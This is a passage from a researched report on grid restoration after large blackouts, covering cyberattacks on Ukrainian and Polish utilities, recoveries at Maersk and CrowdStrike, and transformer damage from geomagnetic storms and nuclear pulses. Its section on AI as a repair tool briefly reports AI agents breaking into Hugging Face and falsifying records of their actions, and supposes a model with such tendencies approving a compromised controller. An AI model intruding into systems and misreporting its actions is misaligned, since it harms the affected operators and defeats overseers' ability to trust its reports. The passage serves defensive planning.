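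Operators need telephones during a restart because dozens of companies must act in the right order. Telephone exchanges have batteries that last for hours, and larger exchanges have diesel generators with fuel for one to several days. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and power stations failed, which slowed the restoration. The Expert Panel on the blackout recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, warns the industry that mobile and landline telephones may work for only a short time after a national blackout.

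Power stations also get harder to start the longer they are off. A steam station is still hot after two hours, but after two days its boiler and turbine are cold, and engineers have to warm them slowly to avoid cracking the metal. For this reason, British generators must tell NESO how long they would need to reconnect if outside power returned after 12, 24, 36 or 72 hours.

If operators reach most substations within the first day, they avoid most of these delays.

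### When no neighbour can help

Without outside help, the length of a blackout across a whole continent would depend more on how many regions could restart alone than on the area affected, since every region with its own black-start stations could begin at once. Several parts of Spain failed to restart alone in 2025, even though crews were rested, telephones partly worked and the equipment was intact. Without live lines nearby, those areas would have had to keep trying as their batteries ran down.

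Regions that restarted successfully could later help restart the others, as parts of Spain did. If the machines worked and operators could trust their control computers, restarting a continental grid would probably take several days, or a week or more in places with poor maintenance or little black-start capacity. This estimate is a judgement based on much smaller events, and Venezuela's blackout is the closest example of the slower case.

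Direct-current links may be less useful for restarting a grid than they appear. All of Great Britain's links to its neighbours are direct-current cables. Older converters at the ends of these cables need a live grid on both sides, so they cannot send power into a dead one. Newer converters can, if the country at the other end has power to spare.

### Great Britain's restoration standard

Unusually, Great Britain has set a legal deadline for restarting its grid after a total shutdown. The government's Electricity System Restoration Standard requires the system operator, NESO, to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. NESO must have this capability by 31 December 2026. A NESO consultation written after July 2026 still gave that date for the start of the standard.

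Whether Britain could meet the 24-hour target is less certain. In 2023 NESO, then called the ESO, estimated from many simulated restarts that restoring 60 percent of national demand would take 32.1 hours on average. NESO has since calculated that if local network companies connected a block of customers every ten minutes, reaching 60 percent would take about a third less time than with existing capability. Cutting failed connections from one in 20 to one in 100 would save 24 percent.

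If the average simulated restart still took 32.1 hours, a one-third saving would cut it to about 21.5 hours. That is within the target but leaves little margin, and many simulated restarts could still take longer than a day. The distribution companies have told NESO they are confident of the ten-minute interval.

Some of the supporting work will miss the deadline. NESO says a change to the Grid Code, the rulebook for companies connected to the network, will not reach the regulator Ofgem for a decision until late spring 2027. It considers having the change in force by December desirable but not critical. Plans to start more of the grid from small local generators will take until about 2028. NESO estimates that a reliable gigawatt from such generators in each region would cut the time needed to reach the 60 percent target by about 21 percent.

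The standard's target for full restoration is five days, but the owners of 83 percent of the generating capacity under contract have confirmed that their stations will have 72-hour resilience, meaning that they could still restart after three days without outside power. A station that the restart had not reached by then might no longer be able to join it.

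## Rebuilding control systems after a software attack

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The companies restored power within six hours but went without automation for almost a year, according to Lee and Conway's *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, a retrospective by two of the investigators. Both figures matter for a larger attack because crews can often restore electricity by hand, but a grid without working computers takes many more people to run and is harder to restart if it fails again.

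### The repair sequence

Engineers first isolate the control network by disconnecting it from the company's offices, from suppliers who service equipment remotely and from the internet. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), calls this "cyber load shed", by analogy with load shedding on a grid. Operators also stop planned maintenance, so that any further change in the system stands out.

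Until the intruder is gone, operators cannot trust their screens or be sure that their commands will work as intended. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises companies to assume in their plans that the control system is working against them. Lee and Conway write that a utility might even switch off a line on purpose if the alternative is to leave it under the intruder's control.

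Crews then go to the substations, set the equipment to local control and operate the breakers there, reporting to the control centre by telephone or radio. Before they close a breaker, they need to know that the protective relays still work, because many modern relays are small computers whose settings an intruder may have altered.

Technicians erase the affected computers and reinstall their software from clean copies. A substation controller also needs files particular to its site, such as the list that matches each command to a breaker. If those files are lost, engineers have to reconstruct them from drawings and test them again. SANS and E-ISAC therefore recommend locking away copies of these files, along with the installation software.

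Backups used to rebuild control systems have to be older than the break-in. In Ukraine, the intruders may have had access since May 2014, 19 months before the December 2015 blackout, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). A backup made a year before the blackout could have contained their software.

Technicians can then check each file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing it with the hash of the original. They also send test commands to see whether the right breaker moves, and feed test currents into the relays to see whether they trip when they should. Investigators have to find out how the intruder got in, or the attack could happen again. Engineers reconnect the network only after these steps, one part at a time and with new passwords.

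The National Academies say operators must restore control and communications systems at the same time as the grid. They also warn that the authorities might treat hacked equipment as evidence, which could keep repair crews away from it.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

Attackers typically prepare for weeks or months, use the operators' own controls to cut power, and then damage equipment that would help restore it. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and ruined devices that linked some of those substations to the control rooms. Dispatchers could no longer close the breakers remotely, so engineers drove out and closed them by hand. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had 30 substations disconnected for three hours.

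Lee and Conway attribute the quick restoration largely to operators who still knew how to run the network manually, as they did when lightning or a breakdown disabled equipment. It also helped that the attack hit local distribution companies while the high-voltage grid that supplied them stayed live, so nobody needed a black start. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, add that the day was unusually warm and that hospitals kept generators because power cuts were common.

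The computers took far longer to restore. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still operating substations by hand more than two months later. Sobczak and Behr say the worst-hit companies did so for months because they could not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation.

A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation and cut off about 200 megawatts in Kyiv, a fifth of the city's nighttime consumption. Engineers switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. They finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to International Business Times UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

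Dragos found that the malicious software in that attack also tried to disable protective relays, and it thinks the aim was to cause physical damage after the blackout. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, crews who hurried to close breakers might have reconnected equipment with no protection against a short circuit. Manual switching is quick only if the relays work, and checking them takes time.

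The two attacks show that a region can get its electricity back before its computers work again. They are weak evidence about how a whole country would recover, because each affected a small part of a working grid. SANS and E-ISAC rated the 2015 attack's effect as low for the national power system but probably critical for the companies involved.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The farms kept generating, but the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control them. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

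The attackers damaged some controllers and reset other devices to slow repairs. Sites like these usually have no staff, so repairs generally require sending someone out. Reinstalling software may not fix all of the damage. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that an attacker can permanently damage industrial devices that do not verify their firmware. Companies therefore need plans for replacing equipment as well as restoring its data.

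Security software blocked the attack on the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, lost a steam turbine and its water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the repair in unusual detail.

Operators reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or power. But the operators began the repairs at about 7:30 a.m., and the intruder was active in the network until about 10:10 and could have undone them. The staff didn't suspect an intruder at first, because they assumed that a contractor working at the plant that day had made a mistake.

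Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. Another controller, which the intruder had used to enter the plant, never started again. Investigators needed more than three months to work out the route of the attack.

A utility whose customers had no heat would probably restore service before it knew how the intruder had got in. That is a reasonable risk at one plant, but if hundreds of sites shared the same weakness, reconnecting them all before anyone had found it could lead to a second blackout.

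Poland's experience is less useful for estimating how long a national restoration would take, since the country never had a blackout, but it does show how an attack can multiply the number of repairs. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points out that small wind and solar sites are numerous, often have little money for security, and share standard configurations, so an attack that works at one may work at many. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of how regions might withstand global catastrophes, counts decentralisation as a source of resilience. For power stations, that depends on whether the sites run different software, because a thousand small sites with identical controllers can fail together, and each then needs a repair visit.

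### Maersk and the value of one clean copy

Maersk, then the largest container shipping line, is a better-documented case of a company losing its entire computer network. In June 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to Maersk and other companies around the world. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*. Staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume manually in the meantime, and the attack cost the company 250 to 300 million dollars.

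The ten-day figure comes from Maersk's chairman. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. The two figures may describe different stages, with the main systems working after ten days and the rest later.

Even this pace depended on luck. Maersk kept its directory, the record of who could use which systems, on about 150 servers that backed each other up, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once (Bekker, 2018). NotPetya wiped every copy except one, in a West African office where a power cut had taken the server offline. Bekker places it in Ghana, while Maersk's security chief told a conference that it was in Lagos, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*.

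Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes how Maersk employees recovering from the NotPetya attack flew a hard drive to Britain from an office whose connection was so slow that sending the data would have taken days. Maersk also had trouble with its backups because the index that listed them was on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

A utility whose backups are all connected to its network could lose them in the same way. Keeping a copy offline takes far less work than reconstructing the settings of thousands of devices. The copy has to include the index and passwords needed to use it.

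In other respects Maersk had an easier task than the operators of a national grid would. It had electricity, flights, and consultants who weren't also needed by every other shipping line. Most of its computers were ordinary PCs, which are easy to replace. Containers can also wait a few days while staff do the paperwork by hand, but a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

### CrowdStrike and repairs by hand

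The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 is the best guide to how quickly people can repair very large numbers of machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers kept crashing on startup and could not download a fix. Someone had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

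CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows sensors were running again by 25 July. If half of the roughly 8.5 million affected computers each needed 15 minutes of manual work, the repairs took about a million hours of labor. They were finished within days because the same simple instructions worked almost everywhere and a huge number of people could follow them at once.

One advantage of standardisation is that the same remedy works for every identical machine. A grid would benefit less, because far fewer people know how to reload a substation controller than how to restart a PC, and the settings differ from site to site. The CrowdStrike failure also had a known cause and no intruder, so nobody had to wonder whether a repaired machine was safe.

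### From fifty substations to a whole country

The time needed to visit every site is roughly

T = N × d / C

where N is the number of sites, d is the number of days a crew spends on each and C is the number of crews. Suppose an attack leaves 3,000 substations with controllers that nobody trusts, a crew can rebuild and test one site a day, and 150 qualified crews are available. They would finish in 20 days. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a method that took hours in Ukraine could take weeks elsewhere.

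Ruined controllers can make recovery take much longer. If a fifth of the sites need new ones, the utilities have to find 600. With 100 in stock and manufacturers delivering 50 a week, the last site gets its controller after ten weeks. Doubling the number of crews would not change that date. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to work out in advance how many spares they need and to arrange to borrow from other companies. Borrowing works poorly if the lender is also under attack.

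Skilled staff may be just as scarce. Lee and Conway note that thousands of American gas, water and electricity utilities share contractors even for basic computer support. A contractor with 20 clients can help one quickly, but not all 20 in the same week. Repairs still depend on people driving to substations, while attacks have become faster. Work that took 20 hackers 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds with the software the same attackers built for their 2016 attack.

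If the relays and transformers were undamaged and crews could reach the substations, a country could plausibly restore most of its supply by hand within several days to two weeks, before rebuilding its control systems. The rebuilding would then take months, and perhaps a year at the worst-hit companies. These estimates are judgements based on much smaller cases, and they would be too optimistic if the intruder kept returning or if operating a large grid by hand proved unworkable.

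### Running a grid by hand

Manual operation requires a lot of people. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of about four full-time employees. Staffing 50 substations this way takes about 210 people, and staffing 3,000 takes 12,600. If each person looked after five neighbouring substations, about 2,500 people would be enough for the 3,000, though they would respond more slowly to faults.

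A grid supplied by a few dozen large power stations with staff on site is the easiest to run this way. Governors, the devices that regulate a turbine's speed, adjust each station's output automatically as the frequency changes, and the control centre can telephone the stations to ask for more or less power. Operators can't telephone instructions to thousands of unstaffed wind farms, solar farms and batteries. In Poland the wind and solar farms kept generating, which was harmless because they were a small part of the supply. In a grid with a lot of solar power, operators who could not turn any of it down on a sunny afternoon might struggle to keep the voltage and frequency within limits.

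The Ukrainian companies had automated enough of their substations for the hackers to switch them off remotely, but they were well placed to recover because their staff could still operate the substations manually, which they had to do for months. Many utilities have since moved further from manual operation, and few of the organisations in the SANS Institute's survey could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours.

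Automation gradually erodes these skills. Operators who no longer do routine switching get less practice for an emergency, and when experienced colleagues retire, their replacements may have learned only the automated system. AI-assisted dispatch, in which software recommends how much each power station should produce, could worsen this loss. An operator who has spent years approving recommendations may be slow to work out a safe schedule without them. The size of this effect is uncertain, and regular simulator training or planned days of manual operation could reduce it.

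In 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had engineers attempt a black start on a small isolated grid on Plum Island, near New York, while another team attacked its control systems. The research programme behind the exercise developed ways for crews to take readings and communicate without relying on the utility's own computers. Crews need such tools even when operating a grid manually, because they can see whether a breaker is open but not whether a line 100 kilometres away is overloaded. The island's grid had only a few substations, so the exercise could not show whether a country would have enough trained people.

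### AI as a repair tool

AI could shorten the stages of a repair that consist mostly of reading and comparing. It could search the logs of thousands of devices for signs of the intruder, compare current settings with old backups, and reconstruct missing files from drawings and manuals. The investigation of the smaller Polish plant took more than three months, partly because analysts had few logs and had to test one hypothesis after another. AI might have suggested the right hypothesis earlier, although it could not have recovered the lost logs. It could also guide less experienced technicians through unfamiliar controllers, which would in effect add crews.

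AI would help less where the remedy is already known. CrowdStrike identified its faulty update within hours, and the rest of the delay came from getting to the machines. AI cannot get crews to substations or manufacture spare controllers. In the example of 3,000 substations, halving the time at each site would cut the crews' work from 20 days to 10, but replacing ruined controllers would still take ten weeks.

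AI may also be unavailable when a utility needs it most. The most capable models run in data centres that users reach over communications networks, so a utility in a blackout could lose access to them even if the data centre had its own generators. A utility could keep a smaller model on a computer that is never connected to a network, with its own power supply and copies of the manuals, but it would have to set this up before an attack.

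Whether engineers could trust an AI model to help with repairs would depend on its role in the attack. If people had used AI to carry out the attack, engineers could reasonably use a different copy of the same model, much as they would go on using laptops. They would have more reason for doubt if AI agents had attacked without instructions, or if a fault in a widely used model had caused the blackout. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified some records of their actions, and a model with similar tendencies might approve a controller that was still compromised. The company behind the model might also have withdrawn it during its investigation.

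Engineers can limit this risk by using AI to look for problems but not to make the final decision. They can check whether a file's hash matches the original and whether a relay trips at the right current without relying on an AI's conclusions. Using a model from another developer would also help, provided it did not share the same fault. These checks take up some of the time that AI saves. Even so, AI would probably speed up the months of investigation and rebuilding, when power and communications are back, more than the first few days.

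## What solar storms and nuclear pulses would do to transformers

Crews can reload a hacked controller in a day, but they cannot repair a large power transformer whose copper windings have melted. Two known events, a severe geomagnetic storm and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), could ruin many transformers at once by driving unwanted current through long power lines. Estimates of the damage range from a few transformers to more than 300 because researchers disagree about how strong the currents would be, how much current a transformer can withstand and whether the grid would switch itself off first.

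### How a storm puts current into a transformer

A geomagnetic storm begins when the sun throws out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of charged gas that carries its own magnetic field. The cloud takes 14 to 96 hours to reach Earth, according to the *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* from NERC, which sets the reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grids. When the cloud arrives, it feeds electric currents of millions of amperes in the upper atmosphere. As those currents shift, they change the magnetic field at the ground.

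A changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which is also how a generator works. During a storm this electric field runs along the Earth's surface, and scientists measure it in volts per kilometre. Where the rock underneath conducts badly, a power line offers the current an easier path. It enters the line through the ground connection of a transformer at one end and returns to the earth through a transformer at the other. Its size is roughly

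I = E × L / R

where E is the electric field, L is the length of the line and R is the resistance of the whole loop. Suppose a field of 2 volts per kilometre acts along a 150-kilometre line, and the loop has a resistance of 2 ohms. The field adds 300 volts and drives 150 amps. A transmission line has three sets of conductors, called phases, so each carries 50 amps.

That current is small for such a line, but it alternates so slowly that to a transformer it is almost direct current. It completes between 0.001 and 0.1 cycles a second, according to *A physics-engineering-economic model coupling approach for estimating the socioeconomic impacts* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024), while the grid's own current completes 50 or 60.

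The magnetism in a transformer's iron core reverses with the alternating current, and designers make the core only slightly larger than this normal swing requires. Added direct current magnetises the iron in one direction, so during half of every cycle the core reaches the limit of the magnetism it can hold, a condition called half-cycle saturation.

The magnetism that the core can no longer hold spills into the surrounding steel and copper, where it creates circulating currents that heat the metal, sometimes enough to destroy the transformer. The transformer also draws much more reactive power, which lowers the voltage of the grid around it. It adds harmonics to the alternating current, which are ripples at multiples of the normal frequency, and these can cause relays to disconnect healthy equipment. The low voltage and harmonics can black out a whole region without damaging its transformers.

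### How hot it gets

Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, use this formula for the hottest point in the steel bars that hold the core together:

T = T*(I) × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) + T_oil

- T is the temperature of the hot spot.
- T*(I) is the number of degrees by which the spot would end up hotter than the oil if the induced current I never stopped.
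- t is the time for which the current has flowed.
- τ (tau) is the transformer's time constant. After one time constant, the spot has made 63 percent of its final rise.
- T_oil is the temperature of the insulating oil, which the researchers set at 90°C for a severe storm.

The model uses values of T* and τ for 42 types of transformer from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research organisation. The temperature a transformer can bear depends on its age, so the model's limit is 180°C for those up to 25 years old, 160°C for those between 25 and 40, and 140°C for older ones, which make up 39 percent of the total.

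Suppose a current would eventually heat the spot by 100°C in a transformer with a time constant of ten minutes. The spot reaches 129°C after five minutes, 153°C after ten and 176°C after twenty. A transformer more than 40 years old passes its limit after about 7 minutes, a middle-aged one after 12 and a new one after 23. If the current lasts only two minutes, the spot reaches 108°C and even the oldest transformer survives.

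A stronger current overheats the spot sooner. If the final rise were 300°C, two minutes would heat the spot to 144°C, which is too hot for the oldest group. Something similar may have happened in March 1989 to a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Kappenman (2010), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, estimates that the current that ruined it peaked at about 90 amps per phase for less than two minutes.

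Salem also shows the limits of the formula, since the damage was in the windings and not the steel bars. NERC attributes it to the way the low-voltage windings were connected, which let large currents circulate. South Africa's transformer losses are even harder to explain by heating alone. Its utility, Eskom, reported losing 15 large transformers after the storms of late 2003 (Lloyd's says 12), although the magnetic field there changed at only about a fifth of the rate that blacked out Québec in 1989. Some designs, or some worn transformers, are evidently much weaker than a general model would predict.

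### Québec in 1989 and the benefit of a quick collapse

The blackout in Québec began at 2:44 a.m. on 13 March 1989. Hydro-Québec's grid was vulnerable to solar storms because its lines carried hydroelectric power about 1,000 kilometres from the north of the province, mostly over igneous rock that conducts poorly. To hold the voltage steady over such distances, the grid relied on static VAR compensators, which supply or absorb reactive power as needed.

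The storm saturated the transformers, and the resulting harmonics tripped seven of these compensators within a minute. The grid lost its voltage support while the transformers were drawing more reactive power, and it collapsed 25 seconds later. Kappenman puts the time from normal operation to complete blackout at 92 seconds.

The speed of the collapse probably saved the transformers from overheating, as *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* points out. In the illustration above, the hot spot would have reached only 14 percent of its final temperature rise after 92 seconds. Once breakers disconnect a line, the loop is open and the induced current stops. Québec did lose some equipment, including two transformers at a power station, but NERC blames a voltage surge as the grid broke apart, not the induced current itself. Most of the grid was fit to restart, and the blackout lasted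 about nine hours.

The Salem transformer failed in the same storm, apparently during a stronger burst about 14 hours later. New Jersey's grid stayed up, so the transformer remained connected and kept heating. A grid that keeps running during a storm can therefore lose more equipment than one that collapses immediately.

### How strong a storm could be

The strongest storm on record, the Carrington event, came before there were any power grids. Between 28 August and 2 September 1859, two disturbances produced auroras visible almost as far south as Panama. Telegraph lines sparked and gave operators shocks. The storm is named after Richard Carrington, a British astronomer who saw a solar flare shortly before the second disturbance. Another great storm, in May 1921, nearly stopped telegraph traffic between the Atlantic coast and the Mississippi.

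*Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, used old records of auroras to estimate that a Carrington-level storm occurs about once in 150 years, with a plausible range of 100 to 250. That is about a 6 percent chance per decade. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* cites another estimate of 12 percent per decade. A coronal mass ejection of similar strength narrowly missed Earth in 2012.

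Nobody measured the electric field during the Carrington storm of 1859, so estimates of the field a modern grid would face in a similar storm vary. NERC tells utilities to plan for 8 volts per kilometre, which it considers the upper limit for a storm expected once in a century. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated a median of 13.6 for a Carrington-type storm, and another study found that a once-a-century storm could exceed 21. The field in Québec in 1989 peaked at about 2.

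### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can cover half the continental United States, though the explosion causes no blast or radiation injuries on the ground. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts by speed.

E1 lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of atoms in the upper air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, producing an intense radio-like wave. The wave can put tens of thousands of volts into cables attached to electronics that run on three or four volts. E1 mainly threatens protective relays, control computers and communications equipment.

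E2 follows and lasts up to about a second. It resembles the pulse from nearby lightning, so utilities' existing surge protection should handle most of it, unless E1 has damaged that protection.

E3 is the part of a nuclear pulse that threatens large transformers. The explosion's electrically charged debris pushes against the Earth's magnetic field, and the field's movement drives near-direct current through long lines, much as a geomagnetic storm does. E3 lasts for minutes, while a storm can last for more than a day, but E3's electric field can be many times stronger.

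The worst feature of a HEMP is that E1 arrives before E3. If E1 disables the relays, they may fail to disconnect the transformers before E3 heats them.

### How many transformers would fail

The main estimates differ in the event they assume and in how they decide that a transformer has failed.

| Source | Event | Test for damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappenman at the engineering firm Metatech, 2008 | Storm like that of 1921 | Current above 90 amps per phase | Over 300 US transformers damaged or destroyed; 130 million people without power |
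| NERC, 2012 | Severe storm | Review by an industry task force of designs and past failures | Voltage collapse; damage mainly to some older transformers |
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Carrington-level storm | Hot spot above a critical temperature | 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and 1–2 years |
| EPRI, 2017 | E3 from one nuclear explosion | Heating model | 3 to 14 US transformers at risk |
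| Rivers and colleagues, 2024 | Storm expected once in 10,000 years | Over a third of an area's transformers above their limits | About 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months to years |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2024 | Storms of various strengths | Current above a heating threshold, such as 75 amps per phase | US economic output falls by 6 billion to over 10 billion dollars a day |

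Kappenman's figures have had the most influence. A National Academies workshop report used them to suggest that such a storm could cost one to two trillion dollars and that full recovery could take four to ten years. In his scenario, the magnetic field changes by 4,800 nanoteslas a minute, ten times the rate in Québec, over a band of latitude that crosses the northern United States. A computer model of the grid then identifies every transformer whose current exceeds the threshold.

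A transformer does not necessarily burn out when its current passes a threshold. Kappenman himself writes that some transformers have survived currents above 30 amps per phase while others have failed well below that, and that he can predict grid collapse more confidently than permanent damage. The figure of 130 million covers everyone in the areas where the grid would collapse, many of whom could have power again within days if their local transformers survived. NERC objects that outsiders cannot check the results because Metatech's software is proprietary.

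EPRI's study of E3 is further evidence that counting every transformer above a current threshold overstates how many are at risk. It found that hundreds to thousands of transformers could receive more than 75 amps per phase, but only 3 to 14 of them would be at risk of heat damage, according to Power Magazine's *Disaster Preparedness*. A long solar storm would give transformers more time to heat up, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. But they suggest that the estimate by Oughton and colleagues, which also relies on current thresholds, is more likely to overstate heat damage than to understate it. That estimate covers only heat damage, so it leaves out the cost of a voltage collapse.

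NERC reached almost the opposite conclusion from Kappenman. It expects a severe storm to do in many places what the 1989 storm did in Québec. Saturated transformers would draw reactive power while harmonics disconnected the equipment that supplies it. Voltage would then collapse before most transformers overheated, and restoration would take hours to days. The Québec blackout supports this account, but according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, NERC did not use a model tested against past storms, and no outside experts reviewed its work. Peter Pry, who served on the staff of the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study nuclear pulses, complained that a small group of industry insiders had written the final draft in secret. Utilities would also have to pay for at least some of the protection if NERC found a greater danger.

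The Lloyd's study did not model voltage collapse. If NERC is right about the collapse, many of the transformers that overheat in the Lloyd's simulation would already have been disconnected. The study's most useful finding is that the chance of a damaging current in an average transformer is more than 1,000 times higher in some American counties than in others, and is highest between Washington and New York. Losing only 10 or 20 transformers there could leave a great many people without power, even though the loss would barely affect the country as a whole.

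Other regions face less risk. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) found that the grid of the western United States and Canada was not at substantial risk. Series capacitors, which block direct current, already protect many of its long lines. Adding similar protection elsewhere would be fairly cheap. Lloyd's cites an estimate of $100 million to fit blocking capacitors to the 1,000 most vulnerable American transformers.

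### The one-in-10,000-year estimate

Rivers and colleagues asked whether a solar storm could cause a global catastrophe, and modeled a much rarer storm than the other researchers did. They estimated the electric field across Europe and North America, used public grid maps to calculate the current in each line, and applied the heating formula. They assumed that if more than 33 percent of an area's transformers overheated, everyone there would lose power until replacements arrived. They estimated that 7.4 million people in Europe (0.99 percent of the population) and 4.1 million in North America (0.86 percent) would lose power.

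The paper has an unusual history. Reviewers at a journal asked for major revisions, and the researchers, who work on food supply in disasters, decided they could not afford to make them. They released the paper unchanged and put the criticisms at the front:

- The data on the Earth's conductivity are too smooth, so predictions for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude.
- Existing magnetic records are too short to support statistics on a storm expected once in 10,000 years. The model uses 37 years of measurements from one station in California.
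- The model assumes that the electric field always runs east to west, and that ground resistance and grid equipment are similar everywhere.
- Each step is an approximation built on the previous one, and nobody has worked out how large the combined error could be.

Rivers and colleagues accept most of this but doubt that corrections would turn a regional disaster into a global one.

The 33 percent cutoff is another weak point. It comes from the practice of buying one spare for every bank of three single-phase transformers, but in the researchers' data, 85 percent of American 345,000-volt transformers are three-phase units, to which that practice does not apply. With fewer usable spares, more areas would stay dark. The model also leaves out voltage collapse, which could protect transformers as it did in Québec. The 1 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide. Still, the researchers assumed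 an extreme storm and most transformers survived in the model, which counts against the idea that a storm would destroy most of a continent's transformers.

### The dispute over HEMP

EPRI then tested how relays withstand E1, and in 2019 it concluded that its research did not support the idea of a blackout lasting months to years across the contiguous United States. It estimated that the pulse could damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of the points where transmission lines end, or about 15 percent if the pulse were stronger.

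The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, rejected that conclusion in a critique published by OTH Journal. It sided with the EMP Commission, which had used measurements from Soviet nuclear tests in 1962 to recommend planning for an E3 field of 85 volts per kilometre. EPRI used peaks of 35 and 24 volts per kilometre.

Suppose, in the heating formula, that a steady field of 35 volts per kilometre would eventually heat a hot spot by 100°C and that the time constant is again ten minutes. After five minutes, roughly the length of the main E3 pulse, the spot is at 129°C and every transformer is within its limit. If the heating grows in proportion to the field, 85 volts per kilometre brings the spot to about 186°C, which is too hot even for a new transformer. A real pulse is not steady and real heating is not exactly proportional,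 but a difference this large in the assumed field could mean mass destruction of transformers instead of minor damage.

The task force also disputed EPRI's relay tests. The EMP Commission had found damage and malfunctions when it injected 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI found malfunctions only between 15,000 and 80,000 volts. EPRI did not name the models it tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether those relays are typical of the grid. It also looked only at the transmission network, not at power stations or local distribution.

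Most importantly, the critics argue that a quick collapse might not protect transformers from a HEMP as it did from the storm in Québec. Breakers interrupt alternating current when it passes through zero. A large direct current can keep the total current from reaching zero, so a breaker may fail to open even if its relay still works. EPRI conceded that its finding on E1 was not conclusive, because nobody knows how damaged relays would behave in a real event.

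Little of this is settled. *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that solar storms pose a risk to the American grid but that its severity is unclear. A storm would most likely cause a wide but fairly short blackout, with long outages where several vulnerable transformers fail close together. The range of possible outcomes is wider for a HEMP, because E1 could disable the protection that would otherwise limit the damage from E3.

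### What carries over to an AI-caused collapse

Software cannot reproduce these currents, because they require a magnetic field that changes across hundreds of kilometres, and no command to a breaker or a power station can create one. A storm also acts on every exposed transformer in a region at once, whereas an attacker would have to work site by site. Estimates of mass transformer loss are therefore best treated as an upper bound on the damage from an AI-caused collapse, not as the expected case. The bound is practical rather than strict, because a software attack could reach places that storms mostly spare, such as grids near the equator.

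The voltage collapse that NERC describes is a closer match for an AI attack, because the grid loses power with most of its transformers intact. But NERC's estimate that restoration would take hours to days depends on working control systems, which the attack might have disabled.

Like a widespread cyberattack, E1 could disable relays and controllers at thousands of sites at once. Utilities would need the same crews and many of the same spare parts after either. Relays burned out by E1 are easier to identify than hacked ones, which may appear to work normally.

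The estimates would apply directly if a government set off a nuclear explosion to destroy an AI's hardware, or if a war involving AI turned nuclear. They would also matter if a solar storm struck while a grid was recovering from an AI-caused collapse. New Zealand's grid operator switched off some circuits before a severe storm in May 2024 and kept the country supplied, according to *Counting the economic cost*, by Lloyd's. Satellites give only 15 to 45 minutes' firm warning of a storm's strength, so an operator without working controls or telephones would struggle to do the same. At the rates estimated above, the chance of a Carrington-level storm during a year spent rebuilding control systems is roughly 1 percent.

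## How long large transformers take to replace

A factory can build a large power transformer in roughly six months to a year, but in 2026 an American utility that orders one usually waits more than two years. Most of the wait comes before work begins, because the factories are fully booked. How fast a grid could replace a few dozen or a few hundred lost transformers depends on whose orders are filled first, how many spares exist and whether the factories have electricity.

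### From order to service

The utility first specifies the voltages, capacity and impedance it needs and the space available at the site, and engineers design a transformer to match. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so they can't keep standard units in stock.

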